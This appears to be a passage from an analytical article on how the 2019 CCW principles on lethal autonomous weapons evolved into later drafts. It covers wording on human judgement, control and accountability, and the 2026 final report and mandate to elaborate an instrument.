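Under principle (c), the operational context helps determine how much human-machine interaction is necessary. In its May 2025 statement, Human Rights Watch argued nearly the reverse, that the level of human control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon at all. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say it would be safe to fire them at tanks in a desert, and that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. It accepted that control need not be absolute, but said that people should exercise it at the time of the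 attack, "not long before".

Moyes had given the chapeau some credit for mentioning ethics, but the mention seems to have had little effect on the agenda. ICRAC (2025) observed the same month that it had been "many years" since ethics was the main focus of substantive discussion in the expert group.

Opinions of the group's work improved once it had a draft that mentioned human control. In 2019 Acheson doubted that the process was making progress. By March 2026 Reaching Critical Will was following detailed work on a possible instrument, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, pressed for strong rules to uphold human control and ethical standards.

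The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went further in August, calling the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC singled out the requirement for human judgement and control, and insisted that states keep the practical measures listed under it. It had never said anything comparable about the 2019 principles. But it also wanted additions so that the text would "not merely restate" IHL, which resembles the old complaint about the principles.

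One addition would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Another would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. An army may lawfully attack the bus only while it is carrying soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it afterwards. A tank's status is far less likely to change.

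The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, and its Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to a preparatory meeting a week later, according to another UN transcript. Many states supported going further. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. During the Review Conference in November, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but a state can favour a treaty without accepting that text as the starting point.

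On 21 November the parties agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". As Minor predicted, the CCW has so far produced no binding rules, though it has come further than she expected. The legal status of the planned instrument is undecided, as was that of the "normative framework" in August 2019, when Wareham asked Gjorgjinski whether it would be legally binding or "another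 type of product".

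## Which wording later texts of the expert group kept and which they replaced

The expert group has almost entirely dropped from its drafts the term "human-machine interaction", which states chose in 2019 instead of human control. By December 2025 the draft referred to "human judgement and control". In 2022 the group left the sentence on accountability and machines out of the clauses on responsibility, but later restored it with few changes.

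These texts differ in standing. The group adopted its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) by consensus. The draft *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) records what the Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, thought states might accept. It dates from 6 May, before that year's second session, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts from 18 May and a final version from 24 May. States had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, but any of them could still reopen it.

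| | 2019 principles | 2022 report | Draft of 6 May 2023 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans retain it for decisions on using weapons | States answer for wrongful acts; people who plan and conduct attacks must obey IHL | Designers should make it possible to attribute responsibility to individuals and states | States, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" |
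| Accountability and machines | Accountability cannot pass to machines; chain of human command and control | No clause | No clause on machines; chain of command and control, without "human" | Neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines; chain of human command and control |
| Human-machine interaction | Should ensure compliance with the law | No clause | Must be consistent with the law | Only "understandable human-machine interfaces" |
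| Human control or judgement | No clause | No clause | Users can interrupt, disable or control the system "where feasible" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" |

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the proposals ranged from a complete draft protocol to a paper on good practices by the United States and five allies. Delegations agreed on hardly anything beyond existing law. They recognised that a state is internationally responsible for its wrongful acts, including any that involve these weapons, and that humans "responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks" must comply with IHL.

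In the 2022 sentence, "responsible" identifies the people in charge of an attack, whereas in principle (b) of 2019 it meant that somebody has to answer for a decision. The 2022 sentence states who has the duty, which the 2019 principles mostly did not, but those people already had the same duty. The group also repeated some of the 2019 chapeau, agreeing that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should continue to guide its work.

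Damico's draft for 2023 was more practical. It called for measures, "where appropriate", to limit a weapon's targets, operating time and area, much as Austria and the ICRC had recommended in 2019. It also came close to a rule on control by requiring that users be able, "where feasible", to interrupt the system, switch it off or otherwise control it. But a commander whose link the enemy had jammed could rely on "where feasible". Users also needed this ability only "as necessary" to comply with IHL, so a government that judged legality by effects could argue that an accurate weapon made intervention unnecessary.

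The draft also changed the role of human-machine interaction in principle (c). In 2019 the interaction was a means of ensuring compliance with the law, while under the 2023 draft the interaction itself "must be consistent with" the law. The new requirement is weaker despite its stronger verb, because an operator who does very little may still break no law.

Some of the draft's practical measures probably survived into the adopted report. In September 2026 the group's later Chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegations that part of his paragraph on such measures was "in essence" in line with the 2023 report's language, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

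### How the clauses on responsibility came back

The fifth part of the rolling text opens with a revised principle (b). It states that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for "their decisions with regard to" autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The next sentence, which calls for this to be considered across the weapon's entire life cycle, is almost unchanged from 2019.

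The revision covers more decisions. Principle (b) concerned decisions to use a weapon, whereas the new clause covers decisions "with regard to" the weapon, such as an engineer's choice of the threshold at which software accepts a shape as a tank. But the group also added "in accordance with applicable international law", which principle (b) lacks, so the new clause depends more explicitly on what the law already requires.

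Principle (d) also remained, including its "responsible chain of human command and control". It now specifies that states "must ensure individual accountability", but it no longer mentions developing or deploying a weapon, only means and methods of warfare that involve its use. To promote responsibility, states should also provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. That is close to what the United States proposed in its 2020 commentary on principle (c), and the clause also adopts the American term "unintended engagements".

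The rolling text omits other parts of the 2019 list, including those on hacking and terrorist groups, on using the technology to uphold the law, and on protecting peaceful uses. It also omits the warning against treating machines as people, though the group wrote that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A clause on bias mentions data sets but does not restore the references to gender and race that were removed in August 2019.

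The revised clauses may still leave nobody accountable in practice. In the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Dutch law institute, argues that current proposals do not close the enforcement gap when a weapon operates without a link to an operator. One of his examples is a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The rolling text calls for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate such incidents but leaves each state to investigate its own forces.

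### What "judgement and control" adds to principle (c)

In the third part of the rolling text, states provisionally agreed that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Under this wording, using a weapon without such judgement and control cannot comply with the law, however accurate the weapon is. Principle (c) had not settled whether compliance required them, and the United States had long denied that the law required control.

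The clause also joins the two rival terms, the American "judgment" and the "control" that supporters of a treaty wanted, but it drops "meaningful". "Context-appropriate" resembles the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and serves much the same purpose as the reference to operational context in (c). The Chair submitted a background paper on the new phrase in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In September 2026, two organisations held a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA's listing.

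The group put most of the new substance into the measures by which states "should" ensure judgement and control:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
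- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The anti-tank shell from the 2018 debate would satisfy the fourth measure. No one can call back its submunitions, but they destroy themselves if they find no target, and the measure's "and/or" wording makes self-destruction sufficient.

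A much less reassuring weapon could also satisfy the same wording. The loitering munition that searches 400 square kilometres, including several villages, for twelve hours without a link meets the fourth measure if it destroys itself at the end of the twelfth hour, and a boundary around 400 square kilometres is still a defined perimeter. A separate clause provides stronger grounds for objection. It prohibits using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". A commander who should expect several civilian vehicles that resemble tanks during the flight would have trouble meeting that test. But lawyers who disagree about what IHL requires would also disagree about the test, and the draft sets no maximum for hours or area.

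The measures do improve on principle (c) by addressing a concern raised by Moyes of Article 36, that commanders would answer for a weapon their institution had already given too much autonomy. Under the rolling text, the state should limit the weapon's operating time, so a ministry that approved a coastal gun for a week of unsupervised firing would have to justify its own decision.

Several questions that states left open in 2019 are still open. The draft requires a human to make the legal assessment but does not require them to make it close to the time of the strike. The phrase "international law, in particular IHL" still neither mentions human rights law nor excludes it. Taken literally, the restriction to military objects would keep these weapons from targeting soldiers, but the draft words it only as a "should", and in August 2026 the ICRC was still asking for an explicit ban on targeting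 people. The draft introduces all the measures as examples, with "inter alia", so a state could choose others.

### The dispute in March 2026

According to Varella, the US delegation challenged the provisional consensus on these clauses when the group met from 2 to 6 March 2026, refusing to accept "human control" and proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that the US wording would not do enough to protect civilians or uphold the law.

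The substitution would have been a significant change, because care and good faith describe how a person behaves, and an officer can show both before launch while having no influence over the weapon afterwards. The commander of the twelve-hour mission might meet the American standard by studying the test results and honestly believing them. Under a standard of "control", what that commander could do in the ninth hour would at least be relevant.

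Varella links the refusal to the US government's dispute that winter with Anthropic, an AI company that prohibits the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The dispute may have hardened the American position, but it cannot have created it, since US diplomats made the same objection in 2018.

Some delegations also repeated the argument that IHL does not use the term "control". Pakistan answered that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present challenges, not by whether the words already appear in the law. The ICRC wanted the text to clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons and to add specific measures. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

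The clauses on responsibility were less divisive, at least for campaigners. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement on the fifth part of the draft, Jennifer Menninger welcomed the continued recognition that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. She also discussed the phrase "chain of human command and control". The draft uses this phrase inconsistently, including the word "human" in the clause on accountability but omitting it from the list of measures for judgement and control.

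The campaign had a more basic objection to the fourth part, which repeats that states should ensure judgement and control "across the lifecycle". The opening line of that part describes its measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, which implies that the measures are not obligations. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), Lauren Barnard asked the group to delete those words because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

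### The final report of September 2026

After the December draft, UNODA lists another rolling text from 5 June 2026, draft reports from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, which the group adopted at the end of its last session.

On 3 September, In den Bosch explained why he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" in it because the word implied a treaty, but "should" would have risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he left the subject to possible negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. In den Bosch sent another four paragraphs, including the clauses on the human role, to an informal meeting that evening.

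Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against diluting it further. Armenia welcomed the Chair's decision to keep human judgement, accountability and a responsible human chain of command and control, but regretted that the draft did not address transfers and diversion. Principle (f) of the 2019 text, on proliferation and terrorism, had partly covered those subjects.

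The adopted report still referred to control and human judgement, as Turkey's reservation about those words shows. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, saying the report does not reflect all the group's progress but provides enough of a foundation for negotiations.

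The report contains an agreed description of the weapons, which the group had lacked in 2019. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Press coverage focused on this definition, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

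Aurel Sari considers this a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that supplies a missile battery with data the battery does not need for firing. In den Bosch maintained that the new formula meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors and weapons the combination that finds and strikes a target may change from one attack to the next. If he is right, a state may not know in advance which equipment its weapons review must cover or which parts people must control.

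### A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument

In den Bosch's draft of 3 September recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the group's elements and decide how the work should continue. The conference met from 16 to 21 November. According to Løvold, whose account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, the text on the screen at about two o'clock on the last morning was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

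The verbs in the group's mandates have hardly become stronger, but their object has become more definite each time. Under the mandate for 2022, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the task for 2024 to 2026 as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument". In 2027 and 2028 the group is again to "elaborate", but this time the instrument itself. According to JURIST, states will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

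Neither JURIST nor Løvold mentions the 2019 principles in connection with this decision. The rolling text of December 2025 reuses sentences from the principles without citing them. The group's 2019 mandate listed the principles by name as a basis for its work, but the mandates for 2022 and 2023 refer only to the group's "recommendations and conclusions". That phrase is broad enough to include the principles, and none of these texts withdraws them.

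### Which states still rely on the principles

Russia still comes closest to treating the principles as sufficient, but at the November conference it reportedly argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. It also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Turkey's reservation in September likewise relied on IHL. A state that opposes new rules has little need of the 2019 list, because the only binding part of the list is the existing law it restates.

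The United States favoured voluntary norms in November, according to JURIST, a modest change from 2019, when it opposed both political measures and a treaty. The new position is compatible with the principles but implies that something should follow them.

Supporters of a treaty now base their case on the newer rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and Varella reports that the number of states taking this view rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during the March 2026 session. At the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Brazil's approach has changed most clearly, since its 2020 roadmap to a treaty had started from the principles.

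Of the first ten delegations to comment on the draft report of 3 September 2026, only Britain mentioned 2019. It referred to how far the group had come "since 2019 and 2023", and so treated the principles as an earlier stage of the work.
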